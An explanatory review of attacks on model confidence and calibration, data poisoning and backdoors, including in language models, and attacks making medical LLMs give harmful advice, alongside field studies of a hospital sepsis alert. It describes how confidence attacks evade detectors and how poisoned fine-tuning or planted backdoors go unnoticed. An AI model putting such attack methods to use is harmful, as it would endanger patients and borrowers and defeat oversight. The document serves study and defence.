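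An attacker who does not know the right answers can still raise or lower a model's uncertainty on every input. Ledda and colleagues tested lowering it on several sizes of ResNet, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10. The attacker had full access to the models. The most effective method pushed every dropout run, or every ensemble member, towards the answer that was already most likely. Uncertainty fell sharply, with no loss of accuracy.

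Ensembles of five networks were the easiest to fool. The attack cut the variance between their members to around one millionth, compared with around one ten-thousandth for networks trained with dropout. Ensembles had stayed better calibrated than single models when pictures were blurred or noisy, so robustness to accidental distribution shift does not imply robustness to attack. A larger ensemble might do better but would need more computation.

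The same experiments included 900 pictures of objects the models had never seen, mixed with 600 familiar ones. Without an attack, the models were more uncertain about the unfamiliar pictures and rejected them first. When the attacker altered the unfamiliar pictures strongly enough, the models began to reject the familiar ones first. In a hospital, a system attacked this way would send routine scans to a doctor and process unfamiliar ones without a doctor's review.

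### Four attacks and their effect on calibration

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, compared four attacks, all of which must leave the predicted answer unchanged:

- The underconfidence attack minimises the lead of the predicted answer over the runner-up.
- The overconfidence attack minimises 1 − p, so confidence approaches 100%.
- Maximum miscalibration follows Galil and El-Yaniv, with overconfidence for wrong answers and underconfidence for right ones.
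- The random confidence attack picks a target for each input at random and moves confidence towards it. The results look more natural than those of the other attacks but mean very little.

Only the maximum miscalibration attack requires the attacker to know the correct answers. In the main experiments, the attacker could see the model's output probabilities but not its internal workings. The attack program tried a small change to a picture, kept it if confidence moved in the desired direction and the model's answer stayed the same, and then tried another. In the underconfidence attacks, the median number of queries per picture was between 43 and 274.

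They attacked ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer (ViT), a newer design, on CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and German traffic signs. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after each attack.

| Pictures and model | Accuracy | Before | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
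| CIFAR-100, ViT | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
| Caltech-101, ResNet | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| Caltech-101, ViT | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 | 0.364 |
| Traffic signs, ResNet | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| Traffic signs, ViT | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 | 0.454 |

ECE is a poor measure of the overconfidence attack, which looks harmless in the table and even improved ECE in four of the six rows. A model that is right 96% of the time and reports 100% confidence in every prediction has an ECE of only 0.04, even though it reports full confidence in its errors too. An institution that monitored ECE could mistake the attack for an improvement.

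Maximum miscalibration has a theoretical limit. Let q be the model's accuracy and K the number of possible answers. The wrong answers, a share 1 − q of the total, end up with a confidence of 1 and an accuracy of 0, so their gap is 1. The right answers can fall no lower than a confidence of 1/K, because below that another answer would be more likely. Their gap is 1 − 1/K, and so

ECE ≤ (1 − q) × 1 + q × (1 − 1/K) = 1 − q/K

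For ResNet on CIFAR-100, the limit is 0.99. The attack reached 0.606 because the program stopped after a fixed number of attempts.

Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. For traffic signs that ResNet recognised with about 90% confidence, a drop of ten points took 12 queries on average and a rise of ten points took 99. The gap is probably due in part to 90% already being close to the maximum. Starting from 80%, a drop took 9 queries and a rise took 19. Attackers still seem to need fewer queries to create unnecessary work for reviewers than to hide errors from them.

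Obadinma and colleagues also tried three existing programs for detecting altered pictures. The best one separated ordinary evasion attacks on CIFAR-100 from clean pictures perfectly, with an area under the curve of 100%, where 50% is chance. Its score fell to 71% for the underconfidence attack and 52% for the overconfidence attack. Another detector, based on the Mahalanobis distance, reached 90% for the underconfidence attack and 78% for the overconfidence attack. Overconfidence attacks on these pictures were much easier to detect, with scores of 89% to 97%, when the attacker had full access to the model and used a different method.

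An attacker without access to the target can prepare the altered inputs on another model, but the effect is weaker. Pictures altered to make ViT underconfident raised ResNet's ECE from 0.051 to 0.104, or to 0.196 if the attacker had full access to ViT. Averaging the two models did not stop the attack. With full access to ViT, the attack reduced the pair's average confidence from 92% to 64%, while its ECE rose only from 0.028 to 0.048. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the pair's accuracy must have fallen below 69%, which means the attack also changed many of its answers.

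### Language models and backdoors in uncertainty

An attacker can target the confidence that a language model states in its text. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, made small changes to questions and looked for those that lowered stated confidence. Most tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with questions about medicine, questions about common misconceptions, and questions that require several steps of reasoning.

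An attack that replaced words with synonyms reduced average stated confidence by 5.8 percentage points, and one that randomly replaced, swapped or removed words reduced it by 7.6 points. The headline reduction of up to 30% is the worst case. The synonym attack lowered confidence for only 29% of questions, but by an average of 18.5 points for those.

The synonym attack's effect depended greatly on how the user asked for confidence. When Llama-3-8B reasoned through a medical question and gave one figure at the end, the attack lowered its average confidence from 89.1% to 85.8%. When it also gave a figure for each step, the average fell from 58.1% to 44.8%.

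The synonym attack also changed the answer in 22% of the cases that the models had originally got right, and the attack that could remove words did so in 42%. Some of those edits may have changed the question's meaning, in which case a new answer is not necessarily a mistake. Obadinma and Zhu also attacked the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. Anyone who could change these might lower the model's confidence in every later answer, including answers to honest users. Most of the defences they tried were ineffective or made matters worse. The models they tested are now old, so the effects may differ in size on current ones.

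In 2024, Zeng and colleagues planted a backdoor in language models that changes the uncertainty calculated from token probabilities, but not the answer, when a trigger appears in the input. A bank that checked only for wrong answers would miss this backdoor, even if its tests included the trigger.

Poisoning can also make a model confident when it should not be. Obadinma and colleagues describe a 2023 attack that alters the training data, without changing any labels, so that the model becomes very confident about inputs near an unfamiliar one the attacker has chosen. A fraudster could use a similar attack against a lender that refers unusual applications to its officers. The model would treat the fraudster's unusual application as an easy case and would not refer it to an officer.

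### Forced abstention

Suppose a hospital's model reads 10,000 scans a month and passes 5% of them to a radiologist. If an attack that lowers confidence raises this to 20%, the radiologist has 2,000 cases to read instead of 500, which at six minutes each takes 200 hours instead of 50. In their 2024 paper, Ledda and colleagues give a similar hypothetical example in which an attacker alters patients' data so that a system keeps asking for more tests. The attacker needs no medical knowledge, because the attack raises uncertainty for every patient regardless of the diagnosis.

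To do this with altered inputs, the attacker would have to change at least 1,500 scans. Poisoning the training data could produce the same result without altering any later scans. In 2023, Lorenz and colleagues studied poisoning that makes a system abstain too often. A simple version uses contradictory labels. Suppose the training data include 200 scans with one kind of shadow, 190 of them labelled harmless. The model learns that such scans have about a 0.95 probability of being harmless and decides these cases alone. If an attacker adds 180 similar scans labelled as cancer, the labels split evenly, the probability falls to 0.50, and every such scan goes to the radiologist.

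The hospital would probably notice a longer queue, and might find the contradictory labels. A backdoored model could abstain normally until the attacker began adding the trigger to scans. Experiments on ordinary poisoning show that a trigger is much less visible than random label changes. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, randomly changed 20% of the labels in a set of handwritten digits, and the accuracy of one simple classifier fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. When they instead added a small white square to between 5% and 20% of the pictures and relabelled them, accuracy on clean digits changed by at most 1.2 points in each of three classifiers, but the square produced the attacker's chosen answer at least 98% of the time. These backdoors changed answers, not confidence, but the same training procedure could presumably attach a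 trigger to low confidence.

Some defences make it easier for an attacker to force a system to abstain. Obadinma and colleagues cite a method that trains a model to give low confidence to any input that looks altered, so that the system can filter it out. This protects against wrong answers, but an attacker who wants the system to abstain only has to make an input look altered.

### How many poisoned samples an attacker needs

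A large dataset does not seem to protect a language model against a few poisoned records. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Souly and colleagues that planting a backdoor took a nearly constant number of malicious documents in models of very different sizes. If 500 documents were enough for a collection of one million, they would also be enough for ten million, where they would make up only 0.005% of the total.

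Seddik and Seddik offer a partial explanation, based on a model simple enough to solve exactly. A single artificial neuron learns to separate two classes. The attacker takes a share π of one class, shifts those cases by a distance α (the strength of the trigger) and gives them the other label. In a linear classifier, training tilts the boundary by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger then moves a new input by α, so the total effect is proportional to πα². A neuron that can also learn a new feature will build a detector for the trigger, and the effect becomes proportional to πα⁴. To keep the effect constant as π shrinks, the attacker needs

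α ∝ π^(−1/2) for the linear classifier, and α ∝ π^(−1/4) for the neuron that learns a feature

If the poisoned share falls from 1% to 0.01%, the trigger must be ten times stronger for the linear classifier but only about 3.2 times stronger for the other neuron. In tests on three datasets of small images, networks that learn features also needed weaker triggers. In the exact model, the loss of accuracy on clean data is at most proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so it shrinks faster than the share does.

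The theory still requires a stronger trigger as the dataset grows, so it does not fully explain why the number of poisoned documents stayed nearly constant. Souly and colleagues also did not study loan or diagnostic models trained on tables of records. An institution should not assume that the same number applies to its own model, or to a backdoor that changes confidence. It also should not rely on a large dataset for protection, especially since the guaranteed defences against poisoning tolerated only about four bad records in tests.

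### Defences and attackers who know about them

Obadinma and colleagues tested a range of defences against maximum miscalibration. The table shows some of the results for ResNet-50.

| Defence | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE before attack | CIFAR-100 ECE after attack | Traffic signs ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 | 0.419 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 | 0.396 |
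| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 0.035 | 0.431 | 0.160 |
| Adversarial training on confidence attacks | 84.2% | 0.048 | 0.504 | 0.324 |
| Adversarial Attack Against Attackers | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 | 0.071 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 | 0.097 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean pictures but offered almost no protection against attacks, because one fixed temperature cannot undo changes that differ from picture to picture. In each round of adversarial training, the training program finds the change to each input that causes the largest error, then adjusts the model to reduce that error. On CIFAR-100, this lowered accuracy by nine points and still left an ECE of 0.431. Obadinma and colleagues also designed a form of training specifically on confidence attacks, but it worked less well.

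The last two methods adjust the outputs of a finished model. Compression scaling, also the researchers' own design, raises low confidence and squeezes it into a narrower range, on the assumption that a good model is usually right. It had the lowest ECE after the attack in five of the six combinations of image set and model. But the low ECE may make the method look better than it is. Compression appears to keep the cases in the same order, so the wrong answers that the attack made most confident would still be the most confident. If so, abstention would still send the wrong cases to reviewers. The method would also raise confidence in cases that are uncertain for good reason.

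The main comparison used only one kind of attack, and none of the attacks was designed around a particular defence. Its results call for caution because the dropout alarm caught 96% of attacks until Carlini and Wagner designed attacks with it in mind. An attacker who knew that a bank used compression scaling might focus on raising confidence in wrong answers, which the method does nothing to prevent.

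Ledda and colleagues reached a more favourable view of adversarial training in 2024. They attacked 23 adversarially trained image models published by other researchers, with full access to each defended model. They measured a signed version of ECE, which is positive for an underconfident model and negative for an overconfident one. A CIFAR-10 model with 93% accuracy scored 0.27 before the attack, 0.34 after an underconfidence attack and 0.19 after an overconfidence attack. The score of an older model trained on ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, changed more, from 0.06 to 0.20 and −0.20 respectively. Only nine of the 23 models were overconfident after the overconfidence attack.

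Much of this resistance comes from a general lack of confidence. Ledda and colleagues analyse an idealised choice between two answers in which training settles at

confidence = z − β(2z − 1)

where z is the true probability of the likelier answer and β is the strength of the attack used in training. With z = 0.90 and β = 0.20, the model reports 0.74. An attacker then has further to go to make it overconfident. But a lender with a threshold of 0.80 would send that applicant to a loan officer even if nobody attacked the model, so the defence could itself cause the overload that an attacker wants. The lender could lower the threshold, but it would then give up some of the protection.

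The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in a signed ECE, and the 2024 attacks shifted confidence in the same direction for every case. Maximum miscalibration shifts confidence in right and wrong answers in opposite directions, which does more damage but requires the attacker to know more. Both studies found that adversarial training reduces the harm, but neither supports relying on it alone.

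The 2024 study also did not cover every possible attack. One of the 23 models hardly reacted to the attacks, but Ledda and colleagues marked its result as unreliable because its design hides the information their attack method needs, so a different method might succeed. Another model was good at telling familiar pictures from similar but unfamiliar ones, with an area under the curve of 0.84. After an attack on the unfamiliar pictures, this fell to 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

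### From pictures to patients and borrowers

Almost all the evidence on attacks that change a model's confidence but not its answer comes from photographs. An attacker can change every pixel of a photograph slightly without anyone noticing. But a loan application has a few dozen fields, many of which the lender can verify, and changing one may alter the applicant's real chance of repaying. Overstating income is ordinary fraud, which the lender already has reasons to check for. Medical scans are much more like the photographs used in the experiments, but an attacker would have to intercept them between the scanner and the model.

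The attacks on ResNet and ViT also required the model's probabilities and, typically, dozens of queries or more for each picture. A borrower usually learns only whether the lender approved the loan, and would attract attention by applying dozens of times. A broker who submits many applications, or an employee who can see the scores, could attack the model more easily. Attacks prepared on a substitute model avoid both requirements, but they were weaker.

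The ECE figures are large partly because there are many possible answers. With 100 classes, an attacker can push confidence in a right answer down towards 1%. With only "repay" and "default", confidence in the predicted answer cannot fall below 50%, and ECE for a model with 82.8% accuracy cannot exceed 1 − 0.828/2 = 0.59. These limits would not protect a lender that abstains when confidence is below 0.80, because the attacker only has to move confidence across that threshold.

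None of these experiments measured how the attacks affected decisions. Obadinma and colleagues deliberately left out downstream tasks because they vary so much. The number of extra reviews, missed tumours or bad loans from such an attack is therefore unknown and depends on how staff respond to a confidence figure that looks wrong.

A hospital or bank can look for some of these attacks without knowing how they work. It can track the weekly share of cases on which the model abstains, since a sudden rise could indicate forced abstention. To find hidden errors, it can have a person check a random sample of confident decisions. In the perfect attack on the loan model, every decision above the threshold was wrong, so checking ten would have exposed it. Such a check would probably miss an attacker who altered only one application.

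## Tests and field studies in medicine

In experiments, researchers have found that language models are often overconfident about medical questions, and that an attacker can make them give harmful advice. In working hospitals, a widely used sepsis alert performed badly because of weak validation and differences between hospitals, with no sign of an attack. Some attacks would look similar, so a hospital might not know it had been attacked.

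### Confidence when information is missing

Tests of medical language models usually supply all the facts needed for an answer, but doctors often work without some of them. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked five models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams and had the models state their confidence in each answer.

In the first experiment, the researchers added notes of caution to the questions. These ranged from a mild note that some clinical details might be incomplete to a strong one that the information might not support a definite diagnosis. Neither accuracy nor confidence changed much. GPT-5 was right 82.8% of the time with no note and 83.6% with the strongest, while its average confidence fell from 80.9% to 79.8%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) stayed between 0.040 and 0.065. Mistral-7B, a small open model,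 had an ECE of almost 0.5 because it was right only half the time but reported confidence of 97% or more.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues treat the steady confidence as a failure to respond to uncertainty. This seems too harsh, because the notes removed no clinical facts and left the questions as easy to answer as before. GPT-5 would have become less well calibrated if it had lowered its confidence much further. The other four models were overconfident with or without the notes.

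In the second, more demanding experiment, the researchers replaced the correct answer among the four options with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which then counted as the right choice.

| Model | Accuracy, original options | Confidence, original options | Chose "insufficient information" | Confidence, answer removed | ECE, answer removed | Wrong with confidence above 80% |
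|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 19.2% | 69.1% | 0.600 | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 38.2% | 86.3% | 0.486 | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 36.8% | 87.1% | 0.491 | 42.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 15.6% | 97.0% | 0.814 | 82.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 23.8% | 99.8% | 0.760 | 76.0% |

GPT-5 chose "insufficient information" half as often as GPT-4o, but it lowered its confidence much more. If a clinic sent a doctor every answer with a confidence of 80% or less, the doctor would see about 77% of GPT-5's errors in this test, 31% of GPT-4o's and almost none of Llama's. GPT-5's ECE is nevertheless higher than GPT-4o's, probably in part because GPT-5 gave low confidence to some correct choices of "insufficient information". This raises ECE but would do little harm in a clinic.

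Llama's token probabilities were a better warning of uncertainty than its stated confidence. The probability of its chosen option averaged 28%, barely above the 25% expected if all four options were equally likely, while its stated confidence averaged 97%.

The wording of the new option may have exaggerated the problem. A model might work out the right drug and find that it is not on the list. It would then have enough information, and the accurate reply would be "none of these". The newest model tested, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

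### Adding a patient's details step by step

In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.1 between 1% and 100% of the clinical information about a patient, in six steps, and asked for a diagnosis at each step without offering answer choices. The 583 cases came from synthetic patient records, doctor–patient dialogues and medical licensing questions. The study compared 27 ways to estimate confidence. Eleven of them need only the model's text, so they also work on GPT-4.1.

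Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as the models received more information. GPT-4.1's stated confidence rose with accuracy, with a correlation of at least 0.98 in all three sets of cases. In repeated sampling, the share of samples that gave the most common diagnosis tracked accuracy much less closely, with correlations of 0.83 on the licensing questions, 0.36 on the dialogues and 0.11 on the synthetic records.

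Ren and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a patient who reports only a fever, which could mean flu, a cold or pneumonia. A model that has seen flu most often may answer "flu" in every sample, so the agreement between samples reflects how common flu is, not how much the patient has said. In the tests by Biéchy and colleagues, stated confidence never significantly beat repeated sampling, but those questions included all the information the model was meant to have. A clinic that uses a model to interview patients should test its confidence scores on unfinished interviews as well.

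GPT-4.1 could be poorly calibrated despite the correlation of 0.98 between its confidence and accuracy. If accuracy rose from 10% to 60% over the six steps while confidence rose from 90% to 95%, the correlation could be perfect even though the model was extremely overconfident at every step. Each correlation is also calculated from only six pairs of averages.

The best type of method for separating right diagnoses from wrong ones depended on the dataset. Stated confidence worked best on the dialogues and synthetic records but did poorly on the licensing questions, where agreement between samples worked best. The entropy of Llama-3.1's token probabilities had an area under the curve of 0.77 on the licensing questions but 0.50, which is chance, on the synthetic records.

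Token probabilities can mislead partly because some medical terms are long. One wrong diagnosis, "anticholinergic toxicity", consisted of five tokens. The first, "Ant", had a very low probability, but once the model had written it, the other four were almost certain to follow. The average probability was 0.75, which made the wrong diagnosis look fairly reliable.

Ren and colleagues also built their own method, MedConf, which checks a diagnosis against medical texts. It retrieves 15 passages about the proposed disease, from which the language model lists the expected symptoms. MedConf then marks each symptom as supported, missing or contradicted by what the patient has said, and gives a confidence score out of 100. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it gave appendicitis a score of 30 because several decisive symptoms were missing. On the synthetic records with Llama-3.1,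 its area under the curve was 0.129 higher than the average of the other 27 methods. That average includes methods that were close to chance, so the gain over the best of them must be smaller. MedConf also gives attackers a new target, since anyone who could alter the retrieved texts, which include Wikipedia articles, might be able to change the score.

### Risk scores from hospital notes

Many medical models estimate the risk of an event instead of diagnosing a disease. In *CURA*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on patients' notes from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from one medical centre. The models predicted five outcomes, including death within seven days of leaving hospital, which happened to 0.88% of patients.

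Ensembles and dropout sampling made little difference. For seven-day deaths, the Brier score was 0.032 for a model with neither, 0.029 for an ensemble and 0.034 with dropout sampling. CURA, the researchers' own method, which adds two penalties to training, reduced it to 0.015. One penalty discourages confident errors about individual patients. The other pulls the estimate towards the death rate among the patients with the most similar notes. If 3 of 20 similar patients died, for example, it pulls the estimate towards 15%.

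However, none of these Brier scores is good for such a rare event. If the test patients died at the overall rate, predicting a 0.88% risk for every patient would score 0.0088 × 0.9912, or about 0.009, which is better than CURA's score. This is probably because training gave extra weight to the rare deaths, which pushes all the risk estimates up. The models were still useful for ranking patients, with areas under the curve between 0.85 and 0.89. A hospital could use them to decide whom to check first, but it should recalibrate the scores before telling a doctor that a patient has, say, a 10% risk of dying.

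Wang and colleagues also measured false reassurance, defined in their main test as the share of patients who had the bad outcome even though the model was nearly certain their risk was low. In practice, this meant an estimated risk below about 1.3%. CURA had the lowest rate for four of the five outcomes. A model could also achieve this by raising every patient's estimated risk, so a second result is more convincing. When the model handled only the patients it was most certain about and left the rest to doctors, CURA usually missed fewer deaths than the other methods for the same saving in work. The test was retrospective, so no doctor acted on the scores.

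### Poisoned text and malicious instructions

A language model can also give bad medical advice because someone has tampered with its training data. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) planted false medical information in a popular collection of training text. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, the false material made up only 0.001% of the data. Harmful answers rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to draw them out, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

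The effect is modest, but the attacker needs very little access. Developers collect much of their training text from the web, so an attacker may only have to publish false articles and wait. Rare topics are probably the easiest to poison, because there is less correct text to outweigh the false articles. The paper's supplement shows that names of specific medicines were among the rarest medical terms in the collection, while terms for depression, stroke and blood pressure were the most common. Most of the medical terms appeared in research papers and abstracts from PubMed, where it is harder to publish false claims than on an ordinary website.

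Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of known medical relationships, such as which drugs treat which diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful content, and about four-fifths of what it flagged was harmful. Using the filter doesn't require finding the poisoned text or knowing anything about the attack. But the filter can only check claims that the database covers, so it would probably not help with a subtler attack, such as one that makes a model recommend too many scans.

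Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested attacks that require more access. Using notes from real patients, they tried to make models discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations and order unnecessary tests. One attack replaced the normal prompt with a malicious one, and the other fine-tuned the models, training them further on examples with harmful answers. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation.

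| Recommendation | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, malicious prompt | GPT-4o, poisoned fine-tuning | Llama-3.3, normal | Llama-3.3, malicious prompt | Llama-3.3, poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 20.4% | 99.5% | 2.5% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 60.2% | 3.0% | 86.0% | 94.5% |
| MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 95.5% | 98.0% |

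Fine-tuning on clean examples did not cause the same harm. After this fine-tuning, GPT-4o recommended vaccines for 99.5% of patients and dangerous combinations for 0.5%, though its MRI recommendations rose to 45.5%.

The newer models were no safer than the older ones. Llama-3.3 was easier to attack than Llama-2, and GPT-4o was no more resistant than GPT-4. PMC-Llama, a medical model, resisted the malicious prompt, but only because it was bad at following instructions in general.

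Yang and colleagues call the first attack prompt injection, but the attacker in their experiment controlled the model's instructions directly and did not have to hide any in a patient's record. The result therefore shows what a dishonest employee or software supplier could do by changing the hospital's prompt. It is weaker evidence about what a patient could do by adding a sentence to a form.

The fine-tuning attack needed a lot of poisoned data. Harmful recommendations became more common as the poisoned share of the examples grew, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect levelled off only when about three-quarters of the examples were poisoned. This may be consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that a backdoor needs few poisoned documents, because clean examples without the trigger hardly counteract a backdoor. Yang and colleagues wanted the model to give harmful advice for patients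 in general, and every clean example would work against that.

Ordinary tests would probably not reveal the poisoned models. On three sets of medical exam and research questions, GPT-4o scored about the same after poisoned fine-tuning as after clean fine-tuning. The largest fall was from 67.7% to 61.2%, but one of the clean models scored only 61.6% on the same questions. The weights that fine-tuning added to Llama-3.3 tended to be larger when the data were poisoned, which suggests a way to detect tampering. Shrinking the largest weights reduced the success rate of the X-ray attack from 100% to 72%, but had less effect on the attacks that had worked best.

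A doctor would soon notice if one of these attacks made a system advise most patients against vaccination. Unnecessary scans would be harder to spot, because GPT-4o recommended an MRI for 30% of patients even before any attack. A small rise could look like ordinary caution, and someone who profits from scans would have a reason to cause it.

### Hypothetical attacks on hospitals

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 41 security studies and used them to construct eight scenarios of how poisoning attacks might work in a real health system. The paper reports no new experiments, and none of the scenarios describes a known incident.

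In one scenario, a hospital keeps retraining a model that detects pneumonia on X-rays. An employee with ordinary access to the image archive adds about 250 altered images to a training set of a million, and the model then misses pneumonia in one demographic group. In another, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. The clinics' note-taking software accurately records what they say, and the hospital later trains its models on these records. Nobody has to break into a computer, and privacy law makes it difficult to look for patterns across patients' visits.

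The researchers estimate that poisoning would often go undetected for 6 to 12 months, and in some cases for years. They say these figures come from expert judgement. There are no known cases to check them against, so a hospital should not treat them as observed averages.

The researchers give none of the paper's eight scenarios high confidence, a rating they reserve for scenarios with direct support from health-care studies. They give five medium confidence, based on similar studies in other fields, and three low confidence, including the one with paid patients. Much of the evidence that a few hundred poisoned samples are enough comes from general collections of pictures and text. It is therefore reasonable to think such attacks are possible, but the paper cannot show how common they are.

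As a defence, Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing a model with its earlier versions and with models from other suppliers. If the newest version starts to miss pneumonia in one group of patients and the others do not, radiologists would review those cases. This seems sensible, because an attacker would have to corrupt several models in the same way to avoid a disagreement. However, nobody has tested the proposal in a hospital, and every extra model adds to the cost.

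### A sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the curve was 0.63, which the paper's summary calls substantially worse than the developer had reported. Healthcare IT News reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model raised alerts for 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis. Since 7% of the stays involved sepsis, only about one in eight patients with an alert had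 it.

Epic, the developer, reported better figures partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on that order may be correct but give the doctor no new information.

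The model's performance also depended on the hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external tests in which the first version's area under the curve ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

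Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis, and it adapts to local patients using data from each hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had installed the new version. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

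| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve, whole encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Area under the curve, next four hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per true case in the next four hours | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |

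The second version was better than the first at every site. The first had areas under the curve between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. When the second version correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the staff showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

The model still produced many false alarms. Of 1,000 encounters at Michigan, about 41 involved sepsis. The model would flag about 25 of these and miss 16, and it would also flag about 163 patients who did not develop sepsis. Responding to every score would add to the staff's workload, because the model calculates a new one every 15 minutes. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest silencing further alerts for a patient for a set period, such as eight hours.

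The thresholds differed widely, although each site had adapted the model to its own patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the staff might have taken the small number of alerts as a good sign. A hospital has to set its own threshold using local cases, as with the language-model thresholds that Bakman and colleagues tested.

Even these figures may be too favourable. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The study also counted sepsis only if staff had ordered a laboratory culture and antibiotics. A patient whose infection nobody suspected would count as not having sepsis, so the study could not detect cases that both the staff and the model missed.

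Many hospitals have been slow to switch. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Telling an attack from an ordinary failure

The evidence that weak validation and distribution shift cause failures in hospitals is much stronger than the evidence that attacks do. The sepsis studies measured a product in daily use, on hundreds of thousands of real encounters. The attack studies changed models that no hospital was using, and Abtahi and colleagues describe events that are not known to have happened. A hospital with limited money should probably test its models on local patients before it looks for poisoning.

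Neither kind of study shows how many patients came to harm. When the sepsis alert misses a case, the patient suffers only if the staff miss it too or treat it later than they would have without the alert. False alarms take up time and may lead staff to ignore correct alerts. To measure harm, researchers would have to compare deaths or delays in treatment with and without the alert. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that medical AI should be judged by such outcomes, not by a model's capability alone.

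The lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that there have been none, because poisoning can look like ordinary bias. Suppose a pneumonia model misses 15% of cases in most patients but 30% in one ethnic group. The usual explanation would be that the training data contained too few X-rays from that group, or that more of them were mislabeled. But 250 poisoned images could produce the same gap and the same overall accuracy. Since such gaps are common in medicine, hospital staff would have little reason to suspect sabotage.

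The absence of reported attacks is stronger evidence that none occurred when attacks are more likely to be discovered and reported. Suppose someone estimates a 10% chance that a group of hospitals has suffered a poisoning attack, then learns that none of them has reported one. If 90% of attacks would be discovered and reported, the estimate should fall to about 1%. If only 5% would be, it should fall only to about 9.5%. Recalls and adverse-event reports have the same limitation, since they include only failures that somebody noticed and traced to the device.

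Small samples, wrong labels and changes in equipment are common, so an attack is not the most likely explanation for a biased model. D'Amour and colleagues showed that a new type of camera can make one version of an eye-disease model badly calibrated and leave another unaffected. If a model's errors change suddenly after a hospital replaces a scanner, the scanner is therefore a more likely cause than an attack.

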